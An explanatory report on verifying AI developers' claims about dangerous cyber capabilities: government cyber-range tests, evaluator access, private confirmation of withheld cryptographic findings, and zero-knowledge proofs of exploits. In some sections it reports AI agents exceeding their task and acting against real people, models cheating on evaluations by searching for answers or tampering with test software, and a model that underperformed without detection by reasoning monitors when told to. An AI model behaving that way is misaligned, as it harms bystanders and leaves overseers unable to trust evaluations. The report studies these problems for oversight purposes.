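Epoch AI combined results from about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend since early 2025 would have predicted for about seven months later, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

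Epoch AI's review made its own judgement but relied on Anthropic's data. It used published scores, some of which came from developers' own reports or were read off graphs. Epoch AI could correct for known faults in a benchmark, such as ExploitGym's unsolvable tasks, but not for errors in how a developer ran it. The broad result is still fairly secure because several of the large improvements were on benchmarks that outsiders built, including AISI's ranges.

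Epoch AI could not reach the same conclusion about finding flaws. No benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch AI looked at the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations had made public. In April the number was 142% above its 2025 average, and in May it was 262% above.

The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending. Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month on searches and finds ten flaws, then switches to a new model, spends $40,000 a month and finds 35. The company now finds more than three times as many flaws, but slightly fewer per dollar. To measure the model's contribution, it would have to give both models the same code and budget. Nobody had published such a comparison for the organisations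 in the review.

Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and ranked flaws by severity more accurately. The claim about severity now looks doubtful, because maintainers later rated far fewer flaws as high-severity than Claude had.

### Tests of OpenAI's Astra models

The newest outside tests cover two OpenAI models: GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. OpenAI rates both "Critical", its highest level of cyber capability.

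The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real, current software and devices in which nobody had planted a flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. The results by predicted difficulty were odd:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
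| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. The zero in the last row shows little, especially as Irregular does not give the number of Elite challenges or of attempts at each. Irregular is withholding details of the new flaws until the makers of the products have dealt with them, so readers must trust Irregular about those flaws, much as they had to trust Anthropic in April.

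AISI tested both Astra models on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. It published the results on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range simulates the network of a company that does confidential research, and it has much stronger security than The Last Ones. AISI also left out the deliberate weak route that earlier ranges contained, so it didn't know in advance whether a way in existed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

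| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Twelve successes in twelve runs mean the true success rate is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Many headlines instead gave the time and cost of the fastest run, 5 hours 18 minutes and $50. The median run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much.

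AISI gave many caveats about the result. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for attacks. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) adds that one Windows security feature was off for technical reasons and that the software lacked the latest updates. Unlike most companies' networks, this one also had no cloud services or real users. That didn't necessarily make it easier to attack, because a smaller network has fewer ways in.

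AISI made one mistake that clearly helped the models. An error in the network's settings let them reach internal systems without first breaking in. They still had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. So the result is strong evidence that the models can take over such a network from within, but weaker evidence that they can enter it from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

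AISI says a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person directing the model could also improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling". For the same reason, it does not treat GPT-5.6 Sol's failure as proof that the model could never solve the range.

Running such a test is cheap compared with preparing it. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price, while AISI spent five months building the range. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

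### How much access evaluators get

An evaluator's conclusions depend on what the developer allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They then define three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it:

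| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, the model's written reasoning, several checkpoints, versions without safety training | System prompt, topics in the training data, summary of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluators' data, probabilities of each token | Detailed methods behind the developer's tests | At least 20 business days |
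| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal calculations, unrestricted methods of further training | Contents of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Access to token probabilities is one reason the second level helps. A model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then choosing one. Suppose it would give the right one-word answer to a dangerous question 0.2% of the time. An evaluator who asks 50 times will probably never see that answer, but one who can read the probabilities will find it on the first attempt. This works only for short answers, because a longer task such as a network attack takes thousands of tokens and the model could succeed by many different routes.

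The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues explain that, under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. They interpret the Code as requiring at least AL1, including versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, but acknowledge that it can be read differently.

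Practice has often fallen short of this. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat tests that went wrong. This weakens absence claims most, because a model's failure in a hurried test may be the evaluators' fault. AISI ran its Zero Energy tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, from 10 to 13 November, but the range was ready beforehand and the model succeeded, so the short period hardly weakens the result.

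A longer period also carries the risk that, if the developer keeps training the model during the evaluation, the evaluators may finish a careful study of a version that nobody will use.

A developer can give outside testers as little information as a yes or a no. OpenAI once told METR, a non-profit organisation that tests models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This was useful, but METR could not use it to look for mistakes in OpenAI's tests.

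The three access levels do not cover the right to publish. An evaluator with AL3 access who needs the developer's permission to report a bad result provides less assurance to the public than one with AL1 access who can report it freely. Irregular thanks OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed, but does not state whether OpenAI could review or block the report. AISI published a long list of limitations with its Zero Energy results, which suggests it had considerable freedom. However, the results appeared two weeks after OpenAI released the model, too late for outsiders to use them to argue for a delay.

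Developers have real reasons to restrict access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, leaked passwords and access that stays open after a test ends. They want developers and evaluators to agree on standard protections for each kind of access. Google, which supported the work, would benefit from stricter rules for evaluators, but the risks are plausible. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of them by keeping the model on their own servers or by having evaluators work on site.

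The tests can also cause harm directly. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had gone beyond their task during an evaluation and acted against real people. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its work. The models in the Zero Energy tests had no internet access, which was safer, but real attackers would have that access.

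### Models that cheat or recognise tests

Evaluators can't take a model's successes or failures at face value. In July AISI published a study of cheating, which it defined as reaching the goal through actions that the rules forbade or that lay outside the task. It tested five models, with 475 runs each. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Some models searched the web for answers, and others interfered with the software running the test. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

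An automatic scorer would count many of these runs as successes, so somebody has to read the records of the runs scored as successes to support a presence claim. This is one reason evaluators should keep their own copy of the records.

Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test could hold back. Until recently, evaluators could look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test without getting caught, the monitors reading its reasoning did not detect it. OpenAI stresses that this happened mostly when the model was instructed to do it, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

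Astra also seems to recognise many tests. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples when the model was reasoning at length. A model can recognise a test and still do its best, so this isn't the rate at which it underperforms. But together, the two findings mean that when Astra fails a test and its reasoning shows nothing suspicious, an evaluator can be less confident than with earlier models that it lacks the capability.

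The main argument for letting evaluators look inside a model is that they could check whether it is deliberately underperforming. They could tell the model to fail some questions on purpose and try its best on others, then train a simple program, called a probe, to distinguish the two from the model's internal calculations. They would run the probe during the real test. A second method is to train the model briefly on correct answers to similar questions. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably already had the ability, whereas slow improvement more likely means it is learning something new.

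Neither method is conclusive. A probe trained on models told to fail deliberately may miss one that underperforms without being told to, and a model may resist the extra training. Most of the evidence that these methods work comes from models with public weights. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have had full internal access to a closed model. Adding these methods to question-and-answer tests would still strengthen a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a model hiding the capability would have to evade several kinds of test.

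### Whether the tested model is the claimed model

An evaluator who works through an API sees only what the developer's servers send back. The answers could come from another checkpoint or from a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. Such differences can arise without dishonesty, for example when an engineer connects the evaluators to last week's version by mistake or the company changes a filter halfway through the test.

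When the weights are public, outsiders can detect a substitution by comparing the hosted model with their own copy. Suppose their copy answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and the hosted model 60% of the time. With about 360 answers from each, they would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. If they use many different questions, they need fewer answers to each.

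Outsiders have no reference copy of an unreleased model to compare with the one they are testing, but they can check whether the model stays the same. An evaluator could keep a secret set of questions, ask them on the first and last days of the test, and ask them again through an ordinary customer's account if the developer releases the model. Comparing token probabilities makes this check much more sensitive, because the same weights on the same software give almost the same probabilities each time, while two different checkpoints rarely do. But if the developer supplied the wrong model from the start and never released the right one, every comparison would still match.

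The developer could publish a hash of the weights before the test, but the hash would not show that those weights produced the answers. To confirm that, evaluators would need to run the model on computers they control, or use hardware or a cryptographic proof that links the answers to the weights.

Substituting a different model matters more when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability than when it claims that the model has one. If evaluators watch a model take over a network, the developer must have some system that can do it, even if it isn't the model the developer named. Secret human help could explain one success, but is unlikely to explain twelve long runs in four days. However, a developer that wanted to release a dangerous model could give evaluators a weaker checkpoint, and they would honestly report that it had failed. AISI's first test of Mythos Preview shows how easily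 this could happen without any intent to deceive. The checkpoint AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, but according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners already had one that could.

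## Private confirmation by experts and governments

Sometimes only a few outsiders see the evidence for a claim about a dangerous capability, and they agree to keep it secret. They examine the evidence and report their conclusions publicly. Security researchers have long handled unpublished flaws this way. The public cannot check the evidence, so it has to judge the reviewers by what they know, what they saw, who chose or paid them, and what they were free to say.

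### Dan Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw that let attackers make DNS servers give out false addresses, so people who typed in their bank's name could end up on a thief's website. The flaw was in the system's design and affected software from many makers. Kaminsky told a small group of engineers in confidence, and the makers released patches together on 8 July.

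Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw at the Black Hat conference on 6 August. He asked other researchers not to speculate publicly before then, so that administrators would have about a month to install the patches. Some experts objected because they suspected him of repackaging an old flaw. Similar weaknesses in DNS had been public for years. Kaminsky explained the flaw by telephone to two of the doubters, Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security and Dino Dai Zovi, on condition that they kept the details secret. Ptacek then announced that he had been wrong and urged everyone to patch.

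Ptacek's announcement contained no technical evidence, but it was persuasive because he knew the subject, had heard the full explanation and had to retract his own public criticism.

The secret lasted 13 days. On 21 July, Thomas Dullien, a researcher whom Kaminsky had not briefed, published a guess at how the flaw worked. Matasano then posted a full explanation on its blog, apparently by mistake. It soon removed the post, but other people had copied it, and attack code was public within days. When Kaminsky gave his talk in August, the details confirmed what the people he briefed had said.

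### The AMD flaws, 2018

On 13 March 2018, CTS Labs, a small Israeli security company, announced 13 flaws in AMD's processors and chipsets. It had given AMD less than a day's notice, and it withheld the technical details from the public. It acknowledged that it might have a financial interest in the companies it wrote about. The same day, a short seller, an investor who profits when a share price falls, published a report predicting AMD's ruin. Many people suspected an attempt to move AMD's share price.

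Before the announcement, CTS Labs had paid the American security firm Trail of Bits its usual consulting rates to check the findings. Trail of Bits received the written reports and the programs that demonstrated the flaws. Two days after the announcement, it published a summary confirming that the programs worked as described on the hardware it had tested. The firm left the full impact for AMD to judge, told readers that most users faced no immediate risk, and disclosed the payment.

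AMD confirmed the flaws a week after the announcement and promised fixes. It stressed that an attacker would first need administrator access, and that anyone with that access could already do a great deal of damage. So Trail of Bits was right that the flaws were real, and the critics had good reason to think that CTS Labs had exaggerated their severity. AMD's confirmation was stronger evidence than the paid review because AMD would have preferred to deny the flaws.

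### The undisclosed findings of December 2026

Most internet traffic depends on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two older families of methods for exchanging keys and signing data. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency NIST has approved replacements, called post-quantum cryptography. The main ones are ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

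On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, told the owners of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new methods. The NSA wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, and that these discoveries and quantum computing together presented a "significant threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the main paragraphs of the NSA's advisory.

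The NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office wrote in a calmer joint statement the same day that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

Both notices can be true, because an attack that only a wealthy government could afford would endanger classified networks long before it endangered online shopping. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda similarly argued in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) that a threat can be immediate without being widespread. But readers had to work this out for themselves, because the agencies did not say which algorithms were affected or what an attack would cost.

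They also had to guess which discoveries the agencies meant. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published papers about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Otto's article linked the warning to those papers. A warning based on them would have been odd, since the NSA was telling people to adopt the methods that the papers cast doubt on.

On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cleared up the confusion by telling journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, which are in use now, and that it was new and "valid". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and the NCSC kept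 its existing timetable for changing to the new methods.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet "while testing unreleased models". The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

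### How many people checked

By 5 December the NSA, two other US bodies, the NCSC and both companies had vouched for the findings in some form. The British prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's advice. It is unclear how many of these organisations examined the evidence.

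Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and questions about who made it were "for NSA". The NCSC has the expertise to check such a result and may have done so, or it may have accepted the NSA's conclusion. The US agencies reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies", which included the ones making the claim.

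Confirmation by several experts is more reliable when each examines the evidence separately. If each reviewer misses a fatal error 10% of the time, three who work separately and whose mistakes are unrelated will all miss it only 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If one reviewer examines the evidence and the other two repeat the verdict, the chance of missing the error is still 10%, even though the public hears three confirmations.

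The companies' separate discoveries could be a replication, which would be better evidence than any number of endorsements. But the companies did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they found different ones, each would need its own confirmation.

The companies' actions are also evidence. Both have moved up the planned changes to their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. That is expensive, and a company that doubted its own result would have little reason to do it. But they were going to make the changes eventually, so only the extra cost of making them early counts as evidence.

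It is also unclear what "valid" means here. If the attack takes little enough computation to run, reviewers could have tested it directly, as with HAWK. If it takes too much, as the agencies' assurances may imply, they would have had to rely mainly on checking the mathematics, as with AES.

### The lattice papers

Anthropic shared its lattice results privately with several cryptographers on 16 November and published them with machine-checked proofs on 30 November. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) released its own assessment the same day. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG lists its members on its website.

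A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography depends on problems about these grids that are easy to solve with a secret key and very hard without one. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make the calculations faster but may also help an attacker. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed number of components, the number of steps grows roughly as *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of each component. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth.

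Slow growth does not make an attack practical. Suppose an old attack takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²). These are invented formulas, but they behave in the relevant way:

| Size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 | 2^1,280 |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 | 2^2,880 |

The new attack beats earlier attacks at the larger size but is far worse at the smaller one. CIRG found the same pattern for the real standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Even against their smallest versions, the new attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Stronger versions of both standards add components but keep *n* at 256, so they are no closer to the sizes where the new attack would be better.

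CIRG's members used AI models to improve the attack and estimate the resources it requires before concluding that the transition to the new standards should continue. They expect others to improve the attack soon and recommend using the highest security level each application can support. A proof checker could not have provided this assessment, because it cannot determine what a theorem means for people who use ML-KEM.

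CIRG also assessed a negative result. Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and none that would run on an ordinary computer against any mainstream lattice system. The panel considered the results on unstructured lattices meaningful evidence that those systems are secure. But it also asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Without those details, nobody can tell how thoroughly a company tested each system.

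Anthropic chose who saw the results first, and CIRG does not say in its assessment whether anyone paid its members. Neither point matters much now, because any cryptographer who distrusts the panel can read the papers and rerun the proof checker.

### The four cases compared

| | DNS flaw, 2008 | AMD flaws, 2018 | Undisclosed findings, 2026 | Lattice papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Reviewers had publicly doubted the claim | The company making the claim paid the reviewer | US agencies consulted the companies; the NCSC heard from the NSA | Anthropic chose the first readers |
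| Expertise | Security researchers | Security firm | Government codebreakers | Academic and other cryptographers |
| Access | Full explanation by telephone | Reports and working programs | Not disclosed | Full results, two weeks early |
| Public detail | The flaw is real and urgent | The programs work on the hardware tested | New, valid and affecting algorithms in use | Papers, proofs and a technical assessment |
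| Leaks | Full details after 13 days | None reported before AMD's confirmation | Guesses at the algorithm on the first day | Rumours for several days |

The reviewers in all of these cases had sufficient expertise. The undisclosed findings are hardest to assess because the public does not know what the reviewers saw. Trail of Bits explained in only a few sentences what it had received, what it had run and what it had not judged. The NSA could publish a similar account without naming an algorithm, for example by stating whether its own staff had reproduced the attack and at what scale.

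The NSA's own interests also complicate its independence, though it has no obvious reason to flatter AI companies. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that many cryptographers regard the agency as a malicious actor, partly because documents Edward Snowden leaked showed it putting backdoors into standards. Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was exploiting them, which only people with access to classified information can answer. If so, the discovery would be less new than Whitehouse said, but still valid.

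### How the secret began to leak

Information had begun to leak before the official notice. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes a 30 November report that OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff to stop using AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. The report listed the areas of mathematics, including the problems behind RSA and elliptic curves.

In its advisory, the NSA told organisations to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, two of the larger standard curves. From this, Valsorda concluded within hours that the smaller 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, were probably broken or much weaker than expected. The NSA described its list as algorithms outside its existing approved sets, so it may only have been repeating old policy. But it also accepted RSA with 2,048-bit keys in some older systems, and Valsorda's reading is more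 plausible because, by the usual estimates, RSA with keys of that size is easier to break than P-256.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, added to the speculation by writing that the company had been briefed and that people should assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). Soghoian reports that Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken in the cryptographer's sense, which need not mean that anyone can attack it in practice. By 5 December, the mathematician John D. Cook had published *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026). Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed which algorithm is affected.

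As in 2008, an outsider made a good guess from a public warning, and people who had been briefed or had private sources made it more credible. Attackers learn from every confirmation that searching is worthwhile, and they can use any details it contains to decide where to search.

### The case for withholding

Maintainers can often repair a software flaw within a few months, but replacing a cryptographic method takes years because it is built into equipment, certificates and programs worldwide. The NCSC wants the highest-priority British systems changed by the end of 2030. Until then, a published attack could work against any system still using the old method.

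Switching to a new encryption method also does not protect messages already intercepted. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. Publishing a method for breaking the old encryption would help them read it.

In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Knodel's example is the lattice episode, in which the rumours were far more alarming than the result. Even CIRG's website, which went up shortly before its statement, convinced some people that a catastrophe was coming. But the lattice wait lasted two weeks and ended in publication. Anthropic and OpenAI may have to keep the December findings secret until the middle of 2027, even if they wait only until they have changed their own systems, whereas Kaminsky's secret lasted less than a month.

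### The case for wider scrutiny

Organisations cannot replace everything at once, so they need to know which algorithms are weak before deciding what to replace first. NIST's statement of 3 December did not help them. Soghoian points out that it named no algorithms, and that the confidence it expressed in the post-quantum standards seemed to concern only the published lattice work.

Vague warnings also do damage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Prince* that the price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell to a two-year low. Soghoian mainly fears that a hurried worldwide upgrade, without years of planning and testing, could itself take important systems down. As Soghoian understands it, the experts best placed to calm people are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to the findings if they spoke.

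*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an essay by the MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing research, because testing makes cryptography stronger and nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI fairly cite the essay to defend their research, but the same reasoning limits what secrecy can achieve. If adversaries are likely to make similar discoveries, withholding the method gives defenders an unknown amount of time, and they need to know where to focus their work during it.

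The companies could meet much of the demand for scrutiny by naming the affected algorithms and roughly estimating the resources the attack requires, while keeping the method secret. This would help attackers somewhat by confirming where to look. But after Valsorda's analysis and Schneier's report, it would probably help them less than it would help the many organisations that now have to plan from rumours. The case for disclosure is weaker if the rumours are wrong, because attackers may be searching in the wrong place and disclosure would redirect them.

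### Whether the model did the work

Private confirmation mainly establishes whether the artifact works, the first of the four questions. That was nearly all anybody needed to know about the DNS and AMD flaws, since nobody was using them to make a claim about a machine's ability. When the claim is about an AI model, private confirmation doesn't address most of what is in dispute.

Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was valid but did not discuss how it was made. The companies wrote that their researchers found the weaknesses while testing models. This could mean that a model produced a complete attack from one short prompt, or that a team of cryptographers spent months on the problem and used a model to check their algebra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the companies confirmed that their models had found the flaws.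 The companies did not say this in their statement, but it may well be what happened. Their new safeguards against models helping to develop such attacks suggest that they think the models can contribute a great deal.

The companies also did not disclose the cost, the number of attempts or how many other algorithms they had tried without success. Anthropic had been more open in July about its attack on HAWK, disclosing the cost, the human help and, according to The Hacker News (2026), the model's working time of about 60 hours.

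What governments should do depends on how much money and expert help the model needed to find the weakness. If a model can find such a weakness alone for a few thousand dollars, anyone who obtains a similar model could soon do the same, and controlling access to models becomes urgent. If the result took a team of specialists several months, the specialists are a large part of the capability, and restricting the model would remove only some of the danger. The NSA could determine whether the weakness is real from the mathematics alone, but it would also need the logs and access to the checkpoint to judge how much the model contributed.

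## Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

When only a few reviewers have seen the evidence, everyone else has to trust them. Two technologies can reduce the need for trust. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince the public that it has a working exploit without showing the exploit to anybody. A secure enclave lets an evaluator run a secret test on a secret model so that both sides learn only the result.

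### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ana says that two glasses of cola are different brands, and Ben cannot taste any difference. Ben takes the glasses out of the room, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, and asks Ana whether he swapped them. If Ana cannot tell them apart, she will guess right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If she is right all 20 times, Ben will be convinced that the colas differ, but he won't know which brand is which.

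Proofs about computer programs also use random challenges. The prover first commits to an encoded record of a computation, and the verifier then tests the record at random points. A false record will almost certainly fail. To publish a proof that anyone can check later, the prover usually calculates the challenges by hashing what it has already committed to, so it cannot know them before committing. A proof system is sound if a dishonest prover has practically no chance of getting a false statement accepted.

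### Proving that an exploit works

Suppose a developer wants to prove that it can break into a mail server without revealing how.

1. The developer and the verifier agree on the program, for example one compiled version of the mail server.
2. They agree on a condition that should be impossible, such as an outsider running an administrator's command.
3. The developer runs the program on its secret input and records every instruction and every use of memory.
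4. Software turns the processor's rules into equations about this record. The equations hold only if each step follows correctly from the last, every read from memory returns the latest value written there, and the condition occurs.
5. The developer produces a proof that it has a record satisfying the equations, and the verifier checks the proof.

The verifier learns that the developer knows an input that breaks into this version of the server, and usually also learns a limit on the number of steps it takes.

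The cost depends mainly on the number of steps. Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues (2023), in *Cheesecloth*, tested the method on three old flaws that developers had already fixed:

| Program | Steps | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT, an image converter | 5,000 | 2 min 42 s | 416 MB |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 79,000 | 1 h 10 min | 10 GB |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 1,300,000 | 23 h 41 min | 203 GB |

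The paper's text gives figures of 37 hours and 460 GB for OpenSSL, which are higher than those in its table. An ordinary processor would execute the same steps in about a millisecond. The prover and verifier also both had to stay online throughout.

The OpenSSL flaw was Heartbleed, which let attackers read other people's data from a server's memory. To prove that the flaw leaked data, the team had to define a leak precisely, so they marked one user's password as secret and proved that it reached another user's connection. A verifier would have to read those markings to know whether the proof showed a leak.

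Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors*, worked from compiled programs, so they did not need the source code. They report results for nine hacking exercises on a simulated smart lock, in which a successful exploit made the program issue the unlock command. The proofs took between 21 seconds and about 13 minutes to produce and were 269 to 6,048 MB. Anyone could check them later without contacting the prover. The longest exercise took only about 51,000 processor cycles.

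Green and colleagues warn that such a proof may not show how reliably an exploit works. Some defences rearrange a program's memory at random, so an exploit may succeed only for certain arrangements. A prover who supplies the randomness can try thousands of arrangements in private and publish a proof for the one that worked. If the verifier supplies it instead, a successful proof suggests that the exploit works reasonably often.

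Researchers have since developed zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which can prove that a program written in an ordinary programming language ran correctly. A zkVM can handle billions of steps and compress the proof to a few hundred bytes. But it has no operating system, so someone who wanted to prove an exploit against a real mail server would first have to adapt the server or simulate the environment it runs in. Exploits against programs that manage money on a blockchain are easier to prove because those programs already run in a simple, precisely defined environment. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes how a researcher could prove an exploit against such a program while keeping the transactions secret.

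### Google's withheld attack estimate

In March 2026, researchers at Google Quantum AI and three other institutions used a zkVM to support a new result that they did not want to publish in full. Their paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026), estimates that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin and Ethereum in about nine minutes. The computer would need fewer than half a million physical qubits (its basic units), almost 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates. No quantum computer that large exists yet.

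The team withheld the quantum circuits, the sequences of operations behind the estimate, because attackers might one day use them. But they acknowledged that an estimate without evidence could look unscientific, and that unfounded estimates can damage confidence in a cryptocurrency. So they proved that they have two circuits with particular hashes, and that each circuit stays within stated limits on its size and correctly adds points on the elliptic curve in 9,024 tests.

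The checking program generated the tests from the circuit itself, so the team could not choose easy ones. But a dishonest team could make trivial changes to a bad circuit and get new tests each time until one version passed, so the program needed many tests. A circuit that gives wrong answers for more than 1% of inputs has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 random tests. That would be convincing if outsiders had chosen the tests, but a team that could retry might expect to pass after about 100 tries. With 9,024 tests, the chance of passing is below 1 in 2^130 (0.99^9,024), which is too small for retrying to work.

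The proof covers a single addition, and the full attack needs 28. The team published the formula that connects the two, so anyone can check the arithmetic. For the circuit that uses fewer qubits, the total is 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. This is within the 90 million that the paper states for the whole attack. The nine-minute estimate also depends on assumptions about future hardware, such as control electronics that react within 10 microseconds. Google therefore proved the size of one component of the attack, not that a quantum computer could break Bitcoin in nine minutes.

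### The forged proof

On 17 April, Trail of Bits, the firm that had checked the AMD flaws in 2018, published a proof that appeared to beat both of Google's:

| Stated limits for one addition | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |

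Google's original verification code accepted the forged proof. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the firm had exploited mistakes in Google's checking program, not made an advance in quantum computing. The program did not properly validate the secret circuit and could therefore miscount its operations. The forged circuit used about six million Toffoli gates and could not have run on a quantum computer. The claimed count of zero Toffoli gates looks suspicious, but Trail of Bits could have chosen a more believable number.

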